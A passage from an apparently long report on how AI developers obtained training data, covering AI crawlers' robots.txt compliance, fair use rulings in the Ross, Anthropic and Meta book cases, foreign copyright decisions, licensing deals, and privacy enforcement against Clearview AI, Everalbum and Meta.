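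A dispute in Hamburg tested what counts as machine-readable. LAION, a German non-profit, published a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. While building its datasets in 2021, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website to check that it matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated programs.

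LAION won in September 2024 under the research exception. The regional court added, without needing to decide the point, that a ban in plain language might well count as machine-readable, since modern software can understand plain language. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION. It held that the general exception applied too, because Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could recognise such a ban and act on it.

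On this reasoning, a reservation's validity depends on the technology available when the page is copied. The wording that did not bind LAION in 2021 might bind a developer who copies the same page in 2026. AI developers in particular would struggle to argue that no software could read it. The higher court allowed a further appeal, so this may not be final. An owner who wants certainty should use robots.txt as well as prose.

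The AI Act strengthens the rule by requiring makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 describes it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign the code.

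### Whether AI crawlers obey

The best public measurement comes from Kim and colleagues at Duke University, who recorded 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025. For their main experiment, they changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. They began with almost no restrictions, then asked for a 30-second gap between visits, then opened only one section to most crawlers, and finally banned most crawlers from everything. The two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, mainly from search engines.

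Average compliance fell as the rules tightened, from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single open section and 26% for the total ban. Compliance varied widely among developers. In the table, 100% means a crawler requested only what the rule allowed.

| Crawler | Developer | Promised to obey? | One section open | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
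| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Under the total ban, whether a company had promised to obey was a fair guide to whether its crawler did, with Apple as the large exception. The Duke researchers describe a smaller study with a similar result. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited its test site, six had promised to obey and did, while Bytespider had made no promise and did not obey.

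These figures have weaknesses. The experiment tested each rule for two weeks on a single site, and a crawler that had saved an old copy of the file might not have noticed a change. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. Impostors can also use a known crawler's name, so some of the traffic labelled Applebot may not have been Apple's. Scrapers that don't identify themselves are probably a bigger problem. They often use browsers that run without a screen, which obeyed the total ban in about 1% of requests, and nobody can tell from the logs which companies sent those requests.

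### What is replacing the request

robots.txt was built for a web in which the main question was whether a crawler could visit. Owners now often want to allow a visit for search and refuse one for training, and the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to let them do so. Its drafts define standard terms for uses such as search and AI training. An owner can put them in robots.txt or attach them to each page, without knowing any crawler's name. This solves the problem of names, but the result is still a request, and its force will depend on the same courts and the same goodwill.

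Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, went further in July 2025. It began blocking known AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started testing "pay per crawl", which requires a crawler to pay a listed price to get a page. In September 2025 a group including Reddit and Yahoo backed Really Simple Licensing, a format for stating in robots.txt what a developer must pay. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in blocking because it sells protection against scrapers, but site owners also have clear reasons to want it. Unlike robots.txt, which Stein compared to a sign on a lawn, blocking stops a crawler from getting the page, which brings section 1201 into play.

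Restrictions on scraping can also harm people other than AI developers. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) raises this concern, and it has judicial support. In the hiQ case the Ninth Circuit warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". A large platform can also sell what its users wrote without pay. Google and OpenAI both have licences from Reddit, while a small search engine or a graduate student may be unable to afford one. Website owners can answer that they are responding to the crawlers' behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite reports that AI crawlers have knocked websites offline with thousands of requests, which also shuts out researchers.

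### Who kept the norm

ByteDance never adopted the norm of honouring robots.txt, and Apple's record looks poor unless other scrapers were impersonating its crawler. In the Duke test, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI obeyed a robots.txt file that refused all access. But a developer loses little by skipping a university website. Reddit's posts are worth far more, and Reddit alleges that Anthropic kept scraping them, in some 100,000 visits, while publicly claiming to honour robots.txt. If Reddit proves this, Anthropic abandoned the norm when following it meant giving up valuable data.

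Developers are also narrowing the norm of following robots.txt. In late 2025 OpenAI changed its guidance on ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it, to warn site owners that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes a similar position on its equivalent fetcher. The argument has some merit, since people don't expect a browser to consult robots.txt. But a chatbot that summarises a page can deprive the owner of the visit that made crawling worthwhile.

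The Ninth Circuit gave this position some support in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that shopped on Amazon from within the customer's browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had declined to give the assistant a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-crime statute because the customer was the one visiting the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) cautions that the reasoning depends on requests passing through the customer's own computer, and that contract claims remain open. The ruling may not protect a chatbot that sends its requests from its developer's servers.

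In the EU, a valid reservation of rights binds a commercial developer whether or not it has promised anything. American law has so far created an odd incentive not to make promises, because a developer that ignores robots.txt faces one fewer claim if it never said it would honour the file. One of Reddit's claims against Anthropic, under California's unfair competition law, relies on Anthropic's public statement that it honours robots.txt (Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026)). Everalbum similarly got into trouble over what it had told its users.

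## Did training on copyrighted works without permission hold up?

Scraping cases mostly concern how a developer obtained a text, while copyright law concerns the copies it then makes for training. The developer saves the text, cleans it and splits it into short fragments that a model can process, keeping a file at each stage. Each copy infringes unless the owner agreed or an exception applies, and American developers rely on the exception for fair use. Trial judges have twice accepted fair use as a defense for training language models on books. But Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion because of where it got some of the books, and the legal search company Ross lost because it had trained a rival to the product it copied from.

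### The four factors

Because fair use is a defence, the developer has to prove it. The Copyright Act gives judges no formula for combining the four factors.

- The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier makes money from it and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. When Google scanned millions of library books, a federal appeals court in New York called the resulting search index transformative in 2015, because people used it to find books and not to read them. The Supreme Court narrowed the idea in 2023, in a dispute over an Andy Warhol portrait based on a photograph. If a commercial copy has much the same purpose as the original, this factor will usually count against the copier.
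- The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing. This rarely decides a case.
- The amount taken. Copying a whole work can still be fair if the purpose requires it. In the AI cases, how much of the work reached the public has mattered more than how much went into the model.
- The effect on the market for the work, including the market for licences that its owner would normally sell. The Supreme Court once called this "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use".

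The judges below ruled by summary judgment, which means without a trial, because they thought the important facts were not in dispute.

### Ross and the headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Nobody owns the opinions. Ross Intelligence was building a search engine that would answer a plain-English legal question with passages from those opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, but its program also needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers.

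Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 legal memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave its writers a guide to turning Westlaw headnotes into questions, with a warning not to simply copy and paste. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw linked to the headnote. Ross therefore indirectly got much of the content that Thomson Reuters had refused to license.

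Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). No judge had yet decided whether Ross had done anything wrong. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas thought a jury should decide on fair use, but in February 2025 he reversed himself, writing that "wisdom does not always find me". Since the judge changed his mind, Ross's lawyers could hardly have known in advance how the court would rule.

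Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and found that 2,243 had clearly been copied into the questions. Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote, because it had only turned the headnotes into numbers as an intermediate step. Courts had allowed intermediate copying when companies copied a rival's software to make compatible games. Bibas answered that those companies had to copy to reach the underlying ideas, while Ross could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without Westlaw. He decided the fair use factor on amount for Ross because no headnote reached the public, and the factor on the nature of the work because headnotes are not very creative. But Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and Bibas thought it also threatened a potential market in training data for legal AI, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold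 any.

The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It noted that Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and that some law firms had switched. The court called the training step "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, 2026). The judges also pointed out that Ross's program could not write anything new. Copyright lawyers still expect both sides in the generative AI cases to argue over the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

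Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence is a fair example of the problem.

Requesting a licence did not help Ross's case. Ross went ahead after being refused, and Bibas wrote that a jury might see this as bad faith but that it would not change the result.

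### Anthropic's pirated and purchased books

Anthropic also changed how it got its material, and this change mattered. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Anthropic then took millions more from two other pirate collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts the total at over seven million. According to the court's order, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), chief executive Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully.

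Anthropic later became less keen on using pirated books, for legal reasons. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to a few publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

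Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, who also decided X's scraping case, ruled on each kind of copy separately. He held that training was fair use, comparing the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer and learns from many books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but for a separate reason. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* explains that Alsup saw the scanning as only a change of format, because Anthropic replaced a paper copy it owned with a file that took up less space and was easier to search.

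The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic kept the files permanently, including books it had decided never to train on. Buying a copy of a book later did not excuse the earlier download, although Alsup said it might reduce the damages. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reports that he left a trial to decide the damages and whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully.

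Both sides could call this a win. The purchases show that in 2024 a well-funded startup could afford to buy books instead of licensing them or downloading them from a pirate site, which makes it harder to defend the 2021 downloads as necessary.

### Meta's abandoned licensing talks

Meta first tried to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case*. Meta gave up because licensing was harder than it had expected (U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). One obstacle was that publishers often did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, so Meta would have had to deal with authors individually.

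Meanwhile Meta had a cheaper source in pirate collections. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a summary from a service for authors, gives the order of events. Meta downloaded one such collection, LibGen, in October 2022. In spring 2023 the question of licensing went up to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, after which Meta decided to train on LibGen. In early 2024 it downloaded another, Anna's Archive. It used torrents, a system in which people who download a file often also send pieces of it to others.

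Thirteen authors sued Meta, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company two days after Alsup's decision, in the same federal district. But he was much less friendly to the industry than Alsup. His order, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), opens by describing companies as "unable to resist the temptation" to train on protected works without permission, which he thought would be illegal in many circumstances.

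Meta won because the authors argued the wrong harms. They said that its Llama models could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed no more than about 50 words at a time. They also claimed lost licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. He found market dilution the most promising argument. A model trained on novels can generate large numbers of new ones, and readers who buy those may buy fewer of the originals, even if the model never copies a sentence. Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint by comparing it to objecting that schools teach children to write. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored scale, since a model can produce far more competing books than a schoolchild can.

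But Judge Chhabria wrote that the authors "never so much as mentioned" dilution in their complaint. Because he found the training highly transformative, they needed strong evidence of market harm, and they had almost none. The ruling covers only those thirteen authors and does little to show that Meta's practice was lawful. Chhabria predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win.

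The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use with its own purpose, while Chhabria saw the downloads as a step towards training, so the source of the books did not defeat Meta's defence. He postponed ruling on the claim that Meta had distributed books to others while torrenting.

In the table, "for" means that the factor favoured fair use. The Ross column gives Bibas's trial ruling.

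| Factor | Ross | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | Against | For |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

The findings on purpose and market effect matched the result in every case. If a later judge accepts market dilution on good evidence, the market-effect finding for generative models could change, and the result might well change with it.

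### What the pirated library cost

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This greatly increased the possible damages, because copyright owners can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had about 482,000 books, because many of the seven million files were duplicates and only books registered with the Copyright Office in time counted.

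| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the most without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the most for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

That September Anthropic agreed to pay about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. A jury would probably not have awarded $72 billion, and a judge could have cut such an award. But even a 2% chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of over $1.4 billion, which helps explain why a company that had just won on training would settle.

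Alsup has since retired, and his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors and publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the books. The plaintiffs' lawyer called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any models. The deal settles claims about past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

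It is unclear how strong a deterrent the $1.5 billion settlement is. At a guess of $10 for a second-hand copy, buying the 482,000 books would have cost under $5 million, so Anthropic paid roughly 300 times as much. But it had the books for about three years before it started buying copies, and built its first commercial models in that time. Three days before the settlement figure became public, it announced that it had raised $13 billion. Ross, which copied a few thousand headnotes, shut down before the court ruled. A rich company can treat a copyright claim as a cost, while legal fees may bankrupt a small one even if it turns out to be right.

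### Germany, Britain and Japan

Courts abroad have disagreed about something that the American rulings mostly avoided, which is whether the trained model is itself a copy.

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, more or less intact, in reply to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters, and that storing them was copying. It held that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover this, because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adjust, because OpenAI had been at least negligent. The ruling was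 open to appeal.

A week earlier the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite view of a different model. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of them. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, about early versions that sometimes put its watermark on generated pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

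The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had to explain lyrics that appeared in the model's output, while the London court had no evidence that the model held any particular photograph. The London case also shows how much the location of training matters. Nobody has decided whether British law allows the training Getty complained about, because Stability did it outside the UK.

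A copyright amendment that took effect in Japan in January 2019 permits most training, commercial or not, without payment or a right to opt out. It lets people use a work in any way necessary if their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, and it lists data analysis as an example. The use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. In 2024, guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs added that the exception does not cover training a model in order to reproduce a particular creator's expression, and it discouraged collecting works from sites known to carry pirated copies. Developers in Japan therefore had much better legal footing than those in the United States, although both would have been wise to avoid pirate libraries such as LibGen.

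### Developers who paid or used open works

Some developers did not rely on fair use. Adobe released its image generator Firefly in March 2023. It said it had trained the model on openly licensed and public-domain images and on Adobe Stock, its own library of licensed pictures. Adobe advertised Firefly as safe for commercial use and promised to cover some business customers if anyone sued them over its output. That promise mattered because artists had sued Stability AI and Midjourney two months earlier.

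Adobe still faced disputes. Photographers who had uploaded pictures to Adobe Stock years before complained that they had never expected Adobe to use them to train a competitor. Adobe's contract allowed this, and Adobe paid them a bonus, but they could not opt out. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were themselves AI-generated, some with Midjourney, whose makers had trained it without asking permission. In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe over SlimLM, a small language model, alleging that Adobe had trained it on a dataset derived from Books3. If she is right, Adobe did not apply the careful policy it followed for Firefly to SlimLM.

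Ed Newton-Rex tried to show customers which developers followed the careful policy. He resigned from Stability AI in November 2023 because he disagreed with its position that training was fair use, and two months later he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models. To qualify, a model must be trained only on works that the developer owned or licensed, or that were in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. Relying on fair use disqualifies it. The first nine certificates went mostly to music companies. The first language model to earn one, in March 2024, was KL3M, which the legal technology startup 273 Ventures had trained largely on legal and government documents. Certification depends heavily on what developers report about their own data. None of the largest language model developers has adopted the standard, which would require them to retrain nearly all their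 models.

The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, is the best public test of whether developers could have trained competitive models on such text alone. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues described it in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). One of the groups behind it was EleutherAI, whose earlier dataset, the Pile, had included Books3. The team gathered text from 30 sources, including government documents, court opinions, scientific papers, code and old books, and used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma. They compared these with Meta's Llama models of the same size, which were trained on a similar amount of text.

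The larger Comma run scored about 50% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 46% for Llama 2. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 44% against Llama 2's 26%. It did worse on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, scoring 64% against 76%. This pattern fits the training data, because people who write about cooking or football rarely put an open licence on their writing.

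This is good evidence that a developer could have matched a 2023 model of that size without using unlicensed text. It is weaker evidence about larger models, which need far more than two trillion tokens, because the supply of openly licensed text is limited. It also came too late for anyone choosing in 2021, although most of Comma's sources were already available then. The team also had to do a lot of checking, because people often put open licences on works they do not own.

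Developers have also bought licences for some works. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a group representing rights holders, lists deals including OpenAI's with the Associated Press in July 2023 and Axel Springer that December, and Amazon's with The New York Times in May 2025. Universal and Warner, two of the largest record companies, both made agreements with Stability AI in late 2025. Most of these buyers kept training on other people's work without a licence. They paid to get particular material and face fewer lawsuits, and did not make it a rule to ask first. No American court has so far required developers of generative models to ask first, or penalised one for doing so.

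### What remains open for generative models

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who decided that robots.txt is not a lock. He is hearing the combined cases of the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, both sides asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. He had not ruled by mid-November. Authors are on both sides, since Authors Alliance supports OpenAI. The US government also supports OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), but its view does not bind the judge.

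Rijo reports that the publishers are claiming 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for statutory damages, which they may not, the minimum would be $8.1 billion.

Whether dilution counts as harm is an open question. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) supports neither party, thinks it usually doesn't. He argues that copyright gives each owner rights in a particular work, while a general flood of new writing injures writers as a group, regardless of whose books the model learned from. He allows that a narrower version, which he calls indirect expressive substitution, may count in appropriate circumstances. The opposing intuition is that the harm is real and somebody caused it. If copyright can't address harm that falls on everybody at once, a company is safer the more authors it copies from, which seems perverse.

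The judges also disagreed about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Bibas held that they did in the Ross case, and both California judges held that they did not. Copyright Alliance cites the deals above as proof that a real market exists, while Sag argues that owners cannot control a market for transformative uses and that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible. Both may be right about different works, since a developer can plausibly negotiate with a few hundred publishers but not with everyone who has posted text online. It is also unclear whether developers who buy licences weaken their own fair use defence.

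There is also still a dispute over how the source of the copies affects fair use. Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated works to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would consider it only in some cases, as part of the market factor. That is closer to Chhabria's approach than to Alsup's. OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic did to care about the answer, since Sag's brief discusses OpenAI's use of training material from "unsavory sources".

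OpenAI lost in Munich on the issue of memorisation. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a filing in which OpenAI's own expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. That is rare for any one user, but at that rate a service with a billion chats a day would produce some 1,200 daily. Researchers who deliberately test for memorisation find more. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) reports that one Llama model had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, although it had memorised little of most books tested. Chhabria's figure of 50 words concerned only the thirteen plaintiffs' books, so it would not protect Meta against a claim by J. K. Rowling.

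According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the news publishers also complain about retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article and answers from it. Retrieval resembles what Ross did more than training a general model does, because a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot may have no reason to open the newspaper. A judge could easily allow the training and forbid the summaries. Whatever Stein decides, the losing side will probably appeal to the Second Circuit, which allowed Google's book scanning in 2015.

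## Did using people's data unless they object hold up?

Unlike copyright law, which protects whoever wrote a text, privacy law protects the people the text is about. Most developers that trained on personal data used it first and let people object later, if they offered a choice at all. Regulators have often accepted this for public social media posts, provided people were warned and could easily refuse. They have been much stricter about images of faces and broken promises, but have struggled to make some of their penalties stick.

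### Opt-in and opt-out

An opt-in rule lets a company use someone's data only after that person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use the data unless the person objects. People with strong views should make the same choice under either rule, but most people leave settings alone. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. An opt-out rule also does not protect people who never hear about it, such as someone in a stranger's holiday photo.

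The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows both approaches. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. But a company can use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, needs the data for that purpose, and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. People may then object. Developers training on public data in Europe usually rely on legitimate interest. Health data, political opinions and face data used for identification are subject to stricter rules and usually require explicit consent.

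The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. The FTC pursues companies that deceive their customers, and some states have their own privacy laws.

### Why a late objection may achieve little

A developer cannot remove one person's posts from a trained model the way a company deletes a customer's row from a database. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers in the model after each batch of text, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. To subtract one person's posts exactly, a developer would have to know how every later adjustment would have turned out without them. The reliable method is to train again from the beginning without those posts, which is very expensive for a large model.

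Researchers have tried to avoid retraining the whole model. One method divides the data among several smaller models, so that the developer only has to retrain the one trained on the posts, but the combined models often perform worse than a single large one. Another method adjusts the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, though a little further training can sometimes bring the information back.

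OpenAI told Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model was not feasible, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). When someone objects, OpenAI instead adds their details to a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training. It does this only if it can confirm that the details belong to the person asking, which is hard for someone with a common name.

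### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs from public websites, including social media, without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into numbers that describe the face's geometry. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and get back other pictures of the same face, with links to the pages where they appeared, which can reveal the person's name, friends, religion and politics. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, when it had about three billion images. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts the figure at 60 billion.

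Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the company's use of public information, and likened the service to a Google search. The company had not hacked anything, and anyone could have looked at the photographs. But people who put a picture online don't usually expect a stranger with a frame of security camera footage to use it to identify them.

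Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook, which had analysed faces in users' photos by default to suggest whom to tag, paid $650 million to settle a case under this law. In August 2021, an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's free speech defence and let a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) continue.

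Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. It agreed to keep private companies out of its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and to let Illinois residents opt out. To opt out, they had to send Clearview a photograph of their face. Biometric Update reported that a federal judge in a related case sympathised with critics of this system, remarking that people had to put their face in "to keep their face out of the system".

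That related case combined lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers accepted a stake worth 23% of the company's value in September 2023. Each Illinois resident would have got ten shares of this stake, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Some victims objected that they would profit only if the business they were suing did well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), a coalition of states wanted Clearview to at least offer everyone an opt-out.

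In July, the Seventh Circuit (2026) threw out the deal in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, leaving the victims without a settlement more than six years after the exposé. Everyone who had agreed to the deal on the victims' behalf came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had represented the people who would receive only one share. The judges did not object in principle to paying people in equity, or to a settlement that did not restrict Clearview's business.

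European regulators imposed large fines and ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview has no office in the EU and says that EU law does not apply to it. American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. No regulator had reported collecting any of its penalties from Clearview by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Noyb reasoned that managers who travel to Europe are easier to reach than the company.

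Clearview did challenge the British fine. It won in 2023, when a tribunal held that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no jurisdiction, but an appeal in October 2025 overturned most of that ruling. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 and its decision is pending. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute. British law covers a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, and says its work for foreign police falls outside the law. The charity Privacy International replies that only governments themselves can claim that kind of immunity. Clearview has also argued that an order to delete the data could end its business, which would make the order a far greater threat to the company than the fine (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars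 with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### Orders to delete models

The FTC began ordering companies to delete models partly because fines alone let a company keep what it had gained. The best-known of these cases is Everalbum, a photo app company that left face recognition on for most of its users. Everalbum also promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reports that the company used face data from the app in a separate face recognition product.

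The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those pictures and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. The company also had to get express consent before using face recognition on their photos again. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception", and that earlier commissioners had let companies keep such algorithms (World Privacy Forum quotes the statement). The March 2022 order against the former Weight Watchers was the first to require a company to delete algorithms under the federal children's privacy law, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

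The FTC seems much less keen on the remedy since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in 2025. Its leaders say they have moved away from novel legal theories, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. An order that year required Apitor, a maker of robot toys, to delete children's personal information, but Perkins Coie lists no requirement to delete algorithms.

The OkCupid case shows the change most clearly. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, asked the dating site for its data. According to the FTC, OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, and set no limits on their use. Its privacy policy had promised users that they could opt out of such sharing, but OkCupid never told them about the transfer. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, spent years concealing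 it.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars both companies for 20 years from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require deletion, and it includes no fine because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, deleted the photos anyway, along with the models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026)). The FTC could still seek deletion in another case, but a developer would be less worried about that now than in 2022.

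### Meta's European posts

In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would start training AI on their public posts and photos on June 26, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users could object through a form that asked for their reasons. Noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, arguing that Meta should use data only from people who opted in. On June 14 Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin.

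The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion. The board gave its answer in December 2024:

- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a developer must show that the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant.
- Legitimate interest can justify training, but regulators must judge case by case. They should consider whether people could reasonably have expected the use, and what the developer did to limit harm. A developer can help its case by giving people time to object before training and by not requiring a reason.
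- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not by itself make later use unlawful.

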